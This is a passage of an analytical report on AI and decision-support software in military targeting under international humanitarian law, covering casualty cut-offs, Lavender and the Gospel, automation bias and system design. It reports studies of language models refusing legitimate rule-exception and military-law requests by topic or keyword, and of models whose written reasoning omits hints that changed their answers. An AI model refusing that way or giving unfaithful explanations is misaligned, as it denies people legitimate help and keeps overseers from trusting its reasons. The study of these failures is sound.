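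A model can also apply a rule too rigidly. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked language models to help get around rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or subject to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4 per cent of these requests, including ones that raised no separate safety concern. IHL depends heavily on exceptions, including the one in Article 13 for misused hospitals. A model that rejected every plan mentioning a hospital would protect patients but fail to apply that exception.

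Some refusals in the military tests depended more on the topic than on the law. Johns and colleagues found that words such as "engage" seemed to trigger refusals in some models, even when the question was about lawful conduct. In the tests by Li and colleagues, all three closed commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict. No model refused the scenarios set in the former Soviet Union, which involved similar violence and legal problems. A commander should exercise discretion based on the facts of the attack, not on its location or the words used to describe it.

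Formalism would also limit the freedom to spare a lawful target. The trousers that made Orwell hold his fire are as legally irrelevant as the sympathetic portrait of the defendant. An army that wanted a model to recommend restraint in such cases would have to train or instruct it to do so.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Language models can explain their answers fluently, which seems to solve the problem of a score that nobody can explain. Li and colleagues found that explanations can also improve the answers. When five models wrote out their reasoning before recommending a plan, their compliance scores rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The models more often checked in writing whether a target was protected, and then avoided violations they would otherwise have missed.

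This suggests that written reasoning can influence a model's answer, but it does not show that the reasoning includes everything that influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the models changed their answers to match a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Both models date from early 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

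In targeting, the hint could be a line in the briefing saying that the general wants the building destroyed by morning. If that line made the model more likely to approve the strike, its explanation might discuss only the enemy's radios and the thickness of the walls, and a legal adviser who checked those reasons would find nothing wrong.

A model can also discuss a good reason and then act against it. Pattison and colleagues found that models engaged with the reason for setting a rule aside in 57.5 per cent of cases, yet still declined to help. They conclude that the refusals are independent of the models' ability to reason about whether a rule is legitimate.

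People rationalise their decisions too, and an officer who has already decided to strike can write a convincing justification. But investigators can question the officer, compare the answers with what colleagues remember and find out who knew what. A commentary in War on the Rocks gives the example of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, after which a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. If nobody can trace how a model nominates targets, a force cannot learn from its mistakes in this way.

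One advantage of a model is that testers can rerun the same case with a single fact changed. Suppose a model approves a night strike and gives the empty street as its reason. If it still approves the strike when the tester fills the street with people, the empty street did not decide the verdict. If removing a line about a general changes the verdict, the tester has found an influence missing from the explanation. Such tests can expose a false explanation, but they cannot prove that an explanation is complete, because testers cannot vary every fact.

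Paar (2026) argues that AI systems cannot perform the task of a judge, partly because they cannot provide reasoned justifications. For targeting, the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a model's explanation can remind an officer of considerations to check but is poor evidence of how the model reached its verdict. The explanation is therefore not enough to show that the model meets the stricter test of faithful encoding, which requires it to reach its verdicts for the same reasons as a commander.

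### What the models in Maven reportedly do

The United States used language models to plan attacks during its war with Iran in 2026. According to War on the Rocks, the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir and running Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets. Shoker and Dorsey also report that language models helped identify and prioritise targets in Iran. They describe these models as a recent addition to several kinds of AI, since the Pentagon has used machine vision in targeting since 2021. They also describe how a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which began in February 2026, grew into a wider conflict over who sets the limits on military uses of AI.

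The pace was high. War on the Rocks calculates that a widely cited figure of a thousand strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds per decision, but this assumes that decisions are made one at a time, whereas a large force has many teams working at once. Shoker and Dorsey report that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Neither figure shows how long anyone spent on a particular strike.

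Language models have reportedly generated and ranked targets, which is part of a legal assessment. Someone must also judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive and whether planners have taken all feasible precautions. The reports are not evidence that the models made those judgements.

The Pentagon has also reported a use of AI meant to protect civilians. Shoker and Dorsey describe its annual report to Congress on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which built a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and an AI assistant called AskSage. According to the Pentagon, the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment fell by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified this figure, and it does not measure how often the information was right. The centre's staff fell from roughly 40 to nine during 2025, so fewer people were left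 to check the information.

The War on the Rocks commentary presents compliance with IHL as demanding but relatively well defined. It describes British practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether a force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser considers whether it should. Its example of a question that no algorithm can resolve is one for the policy adviser, namely whether to kill a senior commander near an important cultural site while he is in secret talks about a ceasefire. But the survey of officers and scholars suggests that the legal adviser's question can be just as open when it depends on the word "excessive".

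The published tests cannot show how well Claude performs inside Maven, where it works with military data as part of a larger system. Shoker and Dorsey argue that testers should examine that whole system, including the people who use it and how fast they work. They add that the tests companies use to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or military decision support.

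## How numbers meant only as support affect the decision

Many who deny that software can judge proportionality still accept software that informs the commander. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that such systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which can leave people little say in legally significant decisions. Armed forces relied on numerical support long before the current wave of AI, so the distinction between informing and deciding can be tested against past practice.

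### What a damage estimate predicts and leaves out

Collateral damage estimation starts from a proposed weapon and aim point. Staff work out how far the blast and fragments would reach, find the civilian buildings within that distance, and estimate how many people would be inside. If the expected harm is too high, they change the plan and estimate again. In its account of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Human Rights Watch describes an American computer model used to find the weapon, fuse, angle of attack and time of day that would have the most effect on the target with the fewest civilian casualties.

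Suppose six houses stand within the blast area, planners assume four people in each, and each person has a one in four chance of being killed. The estimate is 6 × 4 × 0.25 = 6 deaths. If every household has taken in eight displaced relatives, the correct estimate is 18, and even a perfect model of the explosion would not fix the error. Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting in 2003, told Defense Daily that planners used historical census figures for Iraq, which he was sure were very old.

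An estimate also omits dangers that nobody knows about. In March 2017 an American aircraft dropped a 250-kilogram bomb on two snipers in a building in west Mosul. According to the American investigation, the bomb killed the snipers but also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. The officer who approved the strike did not know that civilians were there. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days.

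Harm that arrives weeks later is easier to foresee, but casualty estimates often omit it. In *Deciding under algorithms*, the legal researcher Geairon describes how a power cut can stop water pumps and disrupt hospitals, and damaged roads can cut people off from food. She says IHL requires attackers to take such effects into account. A strike on an isolated substation might therefore have an estimate of zero deaths because nobody lives within range of the blast, yet still kill patients across a city. In 2003, American forces attacked Iraq's power distribution network mostly with carbon-fibre bombs, which disable equipment temporarily, but Human Rights Watch still expected some of the attacks to have serious consequences.

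A commander who knew how far past estimates had missed could allow for these gaps. When Defense Daily looked into this in 2021, the Pentagon said it was generally not practical to produce statistics on how well a particular estimation tool reduced civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the US Joint Staff, strongly disagreed, citing differences between predicted and actual harm. Garlasco said that without investigations on the ground, nobody checked the predictions against the deaths.

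### From hamlets to cost-benefit analysis

The United States had trusted doubtful figures before, in Vietnam. Under the Hamlet Evaluation System, introduced in 1967, American advisers regularly graded thousands of villages for security and development, and a computer compiled the grades. The grades depended on the advisers' impressions, and officials could manipulate the data, yet the results looked like measurements of progress in the war. Critics later used the term "McNamara fallacy", after the defence secretary of the time, for the habit of ignoring whatever is hard to count.

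Gunneflo and Noll trace the habit to law as well as computing. They follow cost-benefit analysis from American law into American warfare and its decision-support systems, and from there into IHL. They argue that proportionality once allowed discretion within particular rules but has since become a "master norm" that lawyers use to seek compromises much more widely and that lets new technologies pass as lawful.

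If they are right, the distinction between informing and judging was already weak before AI, because a program that fills in both the harms and the benefits leaves the commander little to judge. But Vietnam is a poor argument against numbers in general, because inflated grades misled people there, and officers without grades might have been just as optimistic.

### A number that sends the decision upwards

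Commanders use a damage estimate to judge what a strike might do. If the estimated casualties exceed a cut-off value, the strike needs approval from a more senior officer, who may still grant it. Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor and former army lawyer, explains that the purpose of the cut-off was to make commanders refer difficult decisions to their superiors. Adams (2017) notes that approval can move as far as the highest levels of government.

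Dorsey writes that the United States introduced these values in 2011, but she mentions a threshold of 30 in the Iraq war, which began in 2003. Peter Gersten, a retired air force officer, gave Defense Daily an account that explains the discrepancy. On 7 October 2001, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, an armed drone found a man whom Gersten's team had identified as the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. A military lawyer in Florida objected that the four people around him might be civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards but could not prove it, and Omar drove away. A few months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on numerical limits. The practice therefore began soon after that night and had its present name by 2011.

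Unlike Corn, Gersten says the number was meant mainly for use against lawyers and "other second guessers". With a limit of six and four people present, the general could strike and the lawyers could stand down. Gersten was recalling events twenty years later and plainly resented the lawyers, so his word alone does not establish what the conference intended. But taken together, the two accounts describe a limit that leads to discussion when it is exceeded and can end discussion when it is not.

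A numerical limit also changes what people discuss. The lawyer in Florida wanted to know who the four people were, which is a matter of distinction. A limit of six would have allowed the strike without an answer. It also wouldn't have shown whether four deaths were excessive, though the importance of the target might well have justified them.

The reported cut-offs varied widely. Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing up* reports that planners in Iraq in 2003 needed permission from the president or the defence secretary once they expected 30 civilian deaths. Gersten says the cut-off was also 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander in the later campaign against Islamic State. Officials who spoke anonymously to Military Times (2016) described a sliding scale that depended on the target's value and location. A cut-off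 of zero did not guarantee that no civilians would die, because it applied to the deaths that staff predicted, and those predictions could be wrong. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* reports that a strike at Hatra, in Iraq, killed civilians although its cut-off was zero.

Asking a superior may not have added much scrutiny. The journalist Andrew Cockburn, quoted in Business Insider, writes that a senior air force general reported at least 50 requests to exceed the Iraq threshold and no refusals. Gersten recalled that General Lloyd Austin always told him to do what he thought best. The lack of refusals could mean either that approval was a formality or that officers sent up only requests they could defend, in which case the threshold was working without anyone having to refuse.

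The Pentagon removed the cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018, and a spokesman said it had not found them "either effective or useful". A cut-off can still influence a decision more than an estimate alone, because four deaths already seems acceptable when the limit is six.

### What is known about Lavender and the Gospel

Reports from Gaza describe software being used together with casualty limits. Israel's army has used two well-known systems in the campaign it began there after Hamas-led attackers killed around 1,200 people on 7 October 2023. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) deals with buildings and other objects, and Lavender deals with people.

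Most of the detail about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the program learned the characteristics of known militants and rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be one. Four of them said it marked some 37,000 people. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to check that the target was a man, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

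The army rejects this account. It describes the Gospel as a tool that suggests objects for an analyst to research, and Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence (IDF, 2024). It says an analyst must examine each target independently, another officer must approve it, and a commander must assess the expected harm of each strike.

| Claim | Who makes it | The army's position |
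|---|---|---|
| Analysts use the Gospel and Lavender | The army and its critics | Confirms it |
| Rules on strikes changed after 7 October | New York Times investigation | Acknowledges a change and says its forces kept to the law |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths were permitted for each junior militant | Unnamed officers | Says it assesses each strike individually |
| About 10 per cent of Lavender's identifications were wrong | Unnamed officers | Says Lavender is not a list of confirmed targets |
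| An officer spent 20 seconds on each target | One unnamed officer | Says an independent examination is compulsory |

The army's public statements are not entirely consistent. In November 2023, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, it acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. But Abraham obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military data science centre described a tool that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants. The lecturer said his unit had used it in 2021, and stressed that people make the final decisions. The recording is stronger evidence than an anonymous interview that such a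 tool existed, but it does not show how officers used Lavender two years later.

Much of the disagreement arises because the army describes its rules while the officer describes what he did. Their accounts can both be true, since the procedures may require an independent examination that the officer did not carry out. However, the accounts of six officers cannot establish what every unit did. In *Gaza*, a report on the army's digital tools, Human Rights Watch said it could not document when and where the army used them, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

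The casualty limit has better support than the 20-second figure. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, reported that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October let officers endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike. The reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to select or vet targets, according to Country News. The army has acknowledged that its rules changed, but this does not confirm the limit of 20.

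The error rate is also uncertain. Abraham's sources said the army checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. Ten per cent of 37,000 would be 3,700 people. But officers also said they lowered the rating needed for a strike on days when targets ran short, and that the program then marked more police and civil defence workers. An error rate measured at one threshold does not hold at a lower one. A source who had worked with the program's developers said its training data included employees of Hamas's internal security ministry. If the people who checked the sample used an equally loose definition of a Hamas operative, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

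### How much was software and how much was policy

If the testimony is accurate, people made the choices with the gravest consequences, and none of those choices required an algorithm. Commanders decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target regardless of rank, to strike them at home, to use unguided bombs on the junior members, and to accept up to 20 civilian deaths for each.

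One officer described something close to a natural experiment. He said the limit fell from 15 civilians to five after the first week, which made attacks "really difficult" because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was at home. The limit later rose again. As far as he reported, the software did not change, so the policy determined which of its suggestions became strikes.

The software let the army list far more people as targets. In earlier wars, the officers said, the list held a few dozen senior commanders, and preparing a strike on one of them took long investigation. Nobody could have done that for tens of thousands of junior members. The fixed limit helped to keep up the pace because officers no longer had to weigh each man's importance against the risk to the people around him.

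Software also supplied the estimate that officers compared with the limit. The later part of Abraham's investigation, which Green Social Thought republished, says a program reduced the prewar number of residents in a house by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half had supposedly left, the program counted five people in a house of ten. A Reuters report in Nukta says the Times also found that the army had used a "crude statistical model" to assess the risk to civilians.

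Even with current data, this method can be wrong about individual houses. Families usually flee or stay together, so a house of ten is likely to hold either ten people or none. If each is equally likely, the program would predict five occupants per house, or 500 across 100 such houses. That total would be about right, but the figure for every house would be wrong. With a limit of five, officers could strike all 100 houses, and about half the strikes would endanger ten people. An accurate total is not enough, because the law requires an assessment of each attack. The army says it bases its estimates on a variety of methods and on all reasonably available information. The officers said they stopped watching houses to see who was inside because it took too long.

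### Experiments on deference and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Its best-known military example is from March 2003, when an American Patriot missile battery misclassified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry also found other causes, including a fault in the jet's system for identifying itself, so it is unclear how much the crew's deference to the battery's classification contributed.

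Experiments can separate the causes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked more than 500 people to act as drone operators. They saw a rapid series of images, decided whether one of them showed an enemy or an ally, heard a robot's opinion and could then change their minds. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their decision 58 per cent of the time in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other. They were students and online volunteers with no military training, and had seen each image only briefly, so some willingness to defer was reasonable. Trained officers who could consult the file might keep to their own decisions more often.

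Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew more. This suggests that a short course on a new system could lead officers to trust it more without making them better at judging it. However, the participants were members of the public and the task had a right answer, so the results may not apply to officers making targeting judgements.

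Experienced professionals can still be swayed by how a number is presented. *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (Reyna, Chick and colleagues, 2014) compared a small sample of 36 American intelligence agents, who handled national-security risks for a living, with students and other adults. The same outcomes were described either as lives saved or as lives lost. The wording changed the agents' choices more than the students', and the agents were more confident in their choices.

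Anchoring is a related effect, in which a first number pulls later estimates towards it. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Although they knew the total had no bearing on the case, those who rolled a three gave sentences of about five months on average, while those who rolled a nine gave nearly eight.

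A damage estimate is relevant evidence, so an officer whose judgement moves towards it may simply be taking it into account. The cut-off is a more worrying anchor because the same three expected deaths may seem few beside a limit of 30 and many beside a limit of zero. None of these experiments involved serving officers assessing a strike with a cut-off, so the size of the effect in a headquarters is unknown.

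A medical study found larger effects among experts doing their own jobs. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggested rating was right and 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

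Some evidence also suggests that using AI support can weaken doctors' own skills. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28 per cent of patients before its introduction and in 22 per cent afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall.

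These results apply best to tasks that resemble reading a scan, such as recognising a vehicle or counting people in a courtyard. The percentages do not transfer, because a targeting cell has several people, often has much less time and faces an opponent who tries to deceive it. The comparison is weakest for judging proportionality, which has no equivalent of a biopsy to later prove an officer wrong, so a loss of that skill would be hard to notice.

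### Estimates that stop a strike

People also make terrible mistakes without software. CNA (2018), a study by an American research organisation, attributes about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. One of Abraham's own sources said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, accepts that machine learning could in theory help analysts build a much more accurate picture of a target.

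A better estimate of how many civilians were in the building could have saved over 100 lives in the Mosul strike. The investigating officer concluded that if the officer who approved the strike had known the number, his proportionality assessment would have been "drastically different" and he would have refused.

Software may be most useful for estimating harm that nobody can picture. Geairon describes models that could estimate how long an attack on a substation would cut the power, which districts would lose it, and what would happen to their water and hospitals. Suppose a hospital has generator fuel for four days, and a model predicts that destroying a transformer would black it out for three weeks, while cutting one line would stop an enemy radar for the twelve hours needed. The planner would have a strong reason to cut the line, and might never have thought of it while looking at a map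 of blast distances. However, Geairon warns that the models miss improvised repairs, informal supply routes and the slow damage of closing a school.

Even a cut-off can protect people, perhaps partly through anchoring. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, told Defense Daily that civilian harm falls when commanders hear that the limit is one or five, and rises when the limit is higher. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch thought such numbers force planners to talk about civilians at all. David Deptula, a retired air force general, replied that a limit of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and gives an enemy such as Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. All three assumed that the number would change what commanders did.

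## How to design systems that support lawful targeting

The same damage estimate can lead officers to call off a strike because it shows that a building is crowded, or to approve one faster because the expected casualties fall below a limit. The ministry that buys or builds the system partly determines which happens, because it controls what tasks the software performs and what officers see on the screen.

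### Sorting the tasks

Explicit code suits tasks where competent people with the same facts would all give the same answer. Statistical estimates suit tasks where facts could later prove the answer wrong. Any other task requires a person to make a legal judgement.

| Method | Tasks | How reviewers find mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit code | Check a plan against a register of hospitals, dams and cultural sites; block weapons that a treaty forbids; send back incomplete files; record who decided what, and when | Compare the code with the register, the treaty or the file |
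| Estimate with stated uncertainty | Count the people near a target; predict the blast, the fragments and the length of a power cut | Compare the prediction with what happened |
| Legal judgement | Decide whether harm is excessive, whether a precaution is feasible, and whether two targets offer a similar advantage | Examine the officer's reasons, because no later measurement gives the answer |

Even the tasks in the top row need care. A register contains only the sites that somebody reported, so it may miss a school that moved into a warehouse last month. When the register lists no protected site nearby, the screen should therefore show "no protected sites listed nearby" with the register's date, rather than "no protected sites nearby".

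Treaty bans vary between states and over time. Lithuania left the treaty banning cluster munitions in March 2025, so a list of banned weapons written for its air force in 2024 would now be wrong. Some bans are also vaguely worded. A protocol on incendiary weapons, for example, forbids dropping them from aircraft on a military objective "within a concentration of civilians". Code can identify the weapon and a model can estimate how many people are nearby, but a lawyer may still have to decide whether twelve families camping in an orchard are a concentration.

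Designers also need to split the assessment of military advantage between software and the commander. As Johansen suggested, software can estimate the chance that a bomb will destroy a bridge, while the commander judges how much the bridge matters. For feasibility, a program can list the other weapons in range and calculate how long the aircraft could wait for a market to close, but a person has to decide whether the operation can accept the delay.

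The hardest borderline case is direct participation in hostilities. Civilians who take a direct part lose their protection from attack for as long as they do so. In 2009, the ICRC published guidance that proposed three conditions for direct participation: the act must be likely to cause a certain level of harm, the link between the act and the harm must be direct, and the act must be designed to support one side against the other. Under this guidance, a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front takes a direct part, but one who drives it from a factory to a port does not.

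A camera can follow a lorry, and a model might estimate an 80 per cent chance that its crates hold shells. Whether the delivery is close enough to the fighting to make the driver a direct participant in hostilities is a legal question. If the software combines the two into the label "participant, 80 per cent", the officer cannot tell whether the remaining doubt is about the crates or the law. A better display would show the route and the probability, and leave the driver's status blank until someone fills it in, with the presumption of civilian status shown beside it.

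### Software that may object but never approve

An attack is lawful only if it meets every legal condition, so a program that finds a single breach has enough reason to object. But if it cannot assess whether the harm would be excessive, it has no grounds to approve the attack, even when it finds every other condition satisfied. Armies can therefore let software raise objections without letting it approve attacks. Arkin's governor could also grant permission to fire.

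Some objections will be mistaken. For example, a register may still list a hospital as protected after fighters have taken it over and it has lost its protection under Article 13. A named officer should be able to override such an objection by recording the reason, the warning given and the evidence of misuse.

The main drawback is false alarms. Imagine 1,000 strike plans, of which 20 contain a breach that the software can detect. If it catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980, it will raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. Nearly three in four alarms would be false, and officers would soon learn to dismiss them. Hospitals already have this problem. In 2006, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of electronic prescribing and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts.

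Officers may also mistake a screen without objections for approval. Gersten described a similar effect from casualty cut-offs, where lawyers could stand down if a strike fell below the limit. One remedy is for the software to list what it did not assess, always starting with "whether the harm is excessive". A tired officer may still stop reading the list after reviewing dozens of plans.

### Ranges and sources in place of a single score

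If the ten residents of a house have either all stayed or all fled, an estimate of five occupants is misleading. Reporting an even chance that the house holds ten people or nobody gives the officer a reason to keep watching it.

The display should also give the age of the images, the year of the census and the origin of each report. Without the origin, three programs that draw on one intercepted telephone call can look like three independent confirmations.

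Ranges also have drawbacks. They take longer to read, and an officer who wants to strike can pick whichever end supports the strike. In a city full of displaced people, a realistic range might be "0 to 40" for every building, which wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Ranges can also be wrong. If a program gives 90 per cent ranges, about nine in ten of the true figures should fall inside them. If investigators examine 200 strikes and find the true figure inside the range in only 130, or 65 per cent, the program's ranges are too narrow.

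Developers should also test how much the estimates change when the input changes slightly. In Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), a report on a congressional hearing, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa says that small changes in the input to statistical AI can change the output substantially. If rewording one sentence of an intelligence report changes the estimate of expected deaths from two to nine, the officer needs to know that before relying on either number.

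The case for ranges is mostly arithmetic. Whether officers who see them make better decisions is a question for experiments.

### Reasons first, and time to write them

An officer who has already seen a machine's recommendation may look for reasons to support it. Software could show the evidence but withhold its recommendation until the officer has written why the target matters now, who is at risk and what would make the strike wrong. Investigators would then have a record of the officer's reasons that the recommendation did not influence.

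Making a decision first is not enough. Participants in the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues chose before they heard the robot, and still reversed most of their choices when it disagreed. But they had only seconds and wrote nothing down. In 2021 Zana Buçinca of Harvard University and two colleagues gave people a task about food and tested designs that made them think before they accepted a program's advice, for example by making them decide first or wait for the suggestion. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the program explained its suggestions, but they liked the most effective designs least. Staff under pressure may well try to skip such a step, or paste in the same three sentences each time.

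Dorsey wants planners to build deliberation into the targeting process. She recommends checkpoints where a person must decide, and timelines that depend on the risk, with more time for the most serious proportionality assessments. A strike on a fixed headquarters might require an hour's review, while troops under fire could call for help with no minimum delay.

Deliberation takes time, which limits the pace of a campaign unless the force adds staff. American forces reportedly struck about 340 targets a day in Iran. If one commander and one lawyer together spent half an hour assessing each target, a day's targets would take them 170 hours. With each pair doing ten hours of careful work a day, the force would need 17 pairs, or 50 for a thousand targets a day. These numbers are small for a large force, but they hold only if every pair has the relevant information when it starts.

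Current policy, however, favours speed. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy called for "fast, precise and resilient kill chains", and its 2026 strategy calls for redesigning military work around AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told the hearing that AI in Ukraine had cut decision times from hours to minutes. Delay is also risky, because the target may move or enemy guns may keep firing at a town. And a compulsory pause cannot ensure that an officer uses the time to think.

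### Comparing predicted with actual harm

Dorsey recommends that forces measure the same kinds of harm before and after a strike. If the estimate covers only deaths within the blast area and the investigation also counts patients who died in the resulting blackout, nobody can tell how accurate the estimate was. She would also include reports from the affected community and non-governmental organisations, and use past cases in training so that officers can compare the harm planners expected with the harm that followed. She thinks the duty to take precautions arguably requires this kind of comparison.

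The comparison has to cover individual strikes as well as totals, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a total. Investigators also need a random sample of strikes. If they visit only the sites of strikes that someone complained about, they will miss those where nobody survived to complain or the telephone network was down.

This proposal has the clearest benefit of all because it can correct estimates directly. But it cannot establish what harm is excessive, and engineers should not use its results to label harm as excessive or acceptable, because a strike's lawfulness is judged on the information available beforehand.

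Monitoring civilian harm is also expensive, and armies cut it easily. A Pentagon inspector general's review released in May 2026 found that funding for a civilian-harm data platform had ended, staff had left or moved to other work, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting, according to Military Times. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said at a hearing that the military had limited ability to tell whether AI contributes to wrongful strikes on civilians.

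### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A missile clearly needs such a review, but it is less clear whether decision-support software does. One could treat the software as office equipment, like a map, or treat a program that nominates targets as part of a method of warfare, because it shapes whom the force attacks. The second reading better fits the article's purpose, but the article's wording does not exclude the first.

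A text that government experts adopted in Geneva in September 2026 may widen the range of software that states have to review. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the combination to be "functionally integrated". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari illustrates the difference with a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The older wording would have excluded the station because the battery can fire without it. Under the looser wording, a sensor or an analytical program might count as part of a weapon simply because it can supply data to one, and might then need review under Article 36. The chairman of the talks said the new phrase meant the same as the old one.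 Sari questions that and says it is unclear whether states intended the wider result.

On Sari's reading, software that ranks targets for an autonomous drone might need a review, while the same software ranking targets for a human pilot might not. Yet the risk that officers accept a bad ranking is greater with the pilot, because no officer decides whether to accept the drone's ranking. A ministry can avoid this inconsistency by reviewing the software in both cases.

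In *Combat Code Compliance*, which examines the stages before deployment, Yasmin Afina (2024), a researcher on military AI and international law, questions whether Article 36 reviews suit machine learning and discusses the need for an iterative process. Unlike a rifle, a model may change after it passes review, since a supplier may retrain it every month. Reviewers should repeat the review when the training data change, when the force moves to a different theatre, and when commanders lower the score needed for a strike, as Abraham's sources said they did with Lavender.

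Repeated reviews slow updates, including ones that fix errors. An armed force could reduce the delay by automatically rerunning a fixed set of cases after each update and calling a lawyer only if the system's answers change. States also seldom publish their reviews, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough they are.

A review of the software alone would miss its effect on the staff who use it. In exercises, a force could give the same files to comparable teams, some with the software's recommendations and some without, and plant errors in the recommendations to see who finds them. This would test those staff for automation bias, and the teams without recommendations would keep practising skills they might otherwise lose.

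### Lawyers in the development team

A review comes too late if programmers have already decided what counts as one attack, how unlikely a result must be before the system ignores it, or how much weight to give a child's death. Dorsey wants developers to consider the law at every stage of a system's life, and Afina calls a similar aim "compliance by design". She treats data as an important point for intervention, and discusses its accuracy, its diversity and the use of one fact as a proxy for another. If developers plan to treat frequent changes of phone as a sign of membership in an armed group, for example, a lawyer who knows that displaced families share handsets can object before they train the model.

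In the speed-limit experiment, programs written from a reviewed specification differed less from one another, which is some evidence that early legal advice helps. But lawyers are scarce, and those who help design a system may become reluctant to criticize it. A different lawyer should therefore conduct the Article 36 review.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which records an AI system's legal arrangements inside the technology. An organisation registers each system and ties it to identifiable people or bodies with legal responsibility. A digital legal document governs the system, and a program evaluates the document each time the system acts. The document can include a clause that brings in the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. For military use, the proposal includes an accountable officer and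 treats the mission plan as one of these documents.

The architecture suits tasks that explicit code can do. It could apply the right list of banned weapons to each member of a coalition, refuse to run an unregistered version of a program and withdraw a system's authority when a mission ends. But someone or something still has to apply a clause that contains the word "excessive". If a model applies it, registration records who is responsible for the result but does not require that person to assess the attack. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions, so the case for the architecture so far rests on their reasoning.

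### Where the rival views lead to different designs

A planner considering a strike on a bridge might have an estimate of four civilian deaths. A screen based on the work of Dorsey and Woodcock would show the range behind that estimate, its sources and other ways to strike, along with an empty box for the planner's reasons. Neither of them would have the screen judge whether the strike is proportionate, and Woodcock would also ask how the choice of information had already influenced the planner.

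Zurek, Kwik and van Engers would let the commander delegate explicit legal tests to software. The screen could show which tests the strike passed and the numbers behind each result. Lawyers would have to do most of their work beforehand, on the value functions and the proportionality coefficient. Jensen could accept a verdict from the software if its analysis was correct and commanders remained responsible.

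Wood's argument is about weapons, but it also implies that support software should show a record of its errors. If the law binds the person and not the equipment, the person needs to know how often the software's estimate has been wrong for bridges, at night and in this city. An army could add that record to either of the other screens.

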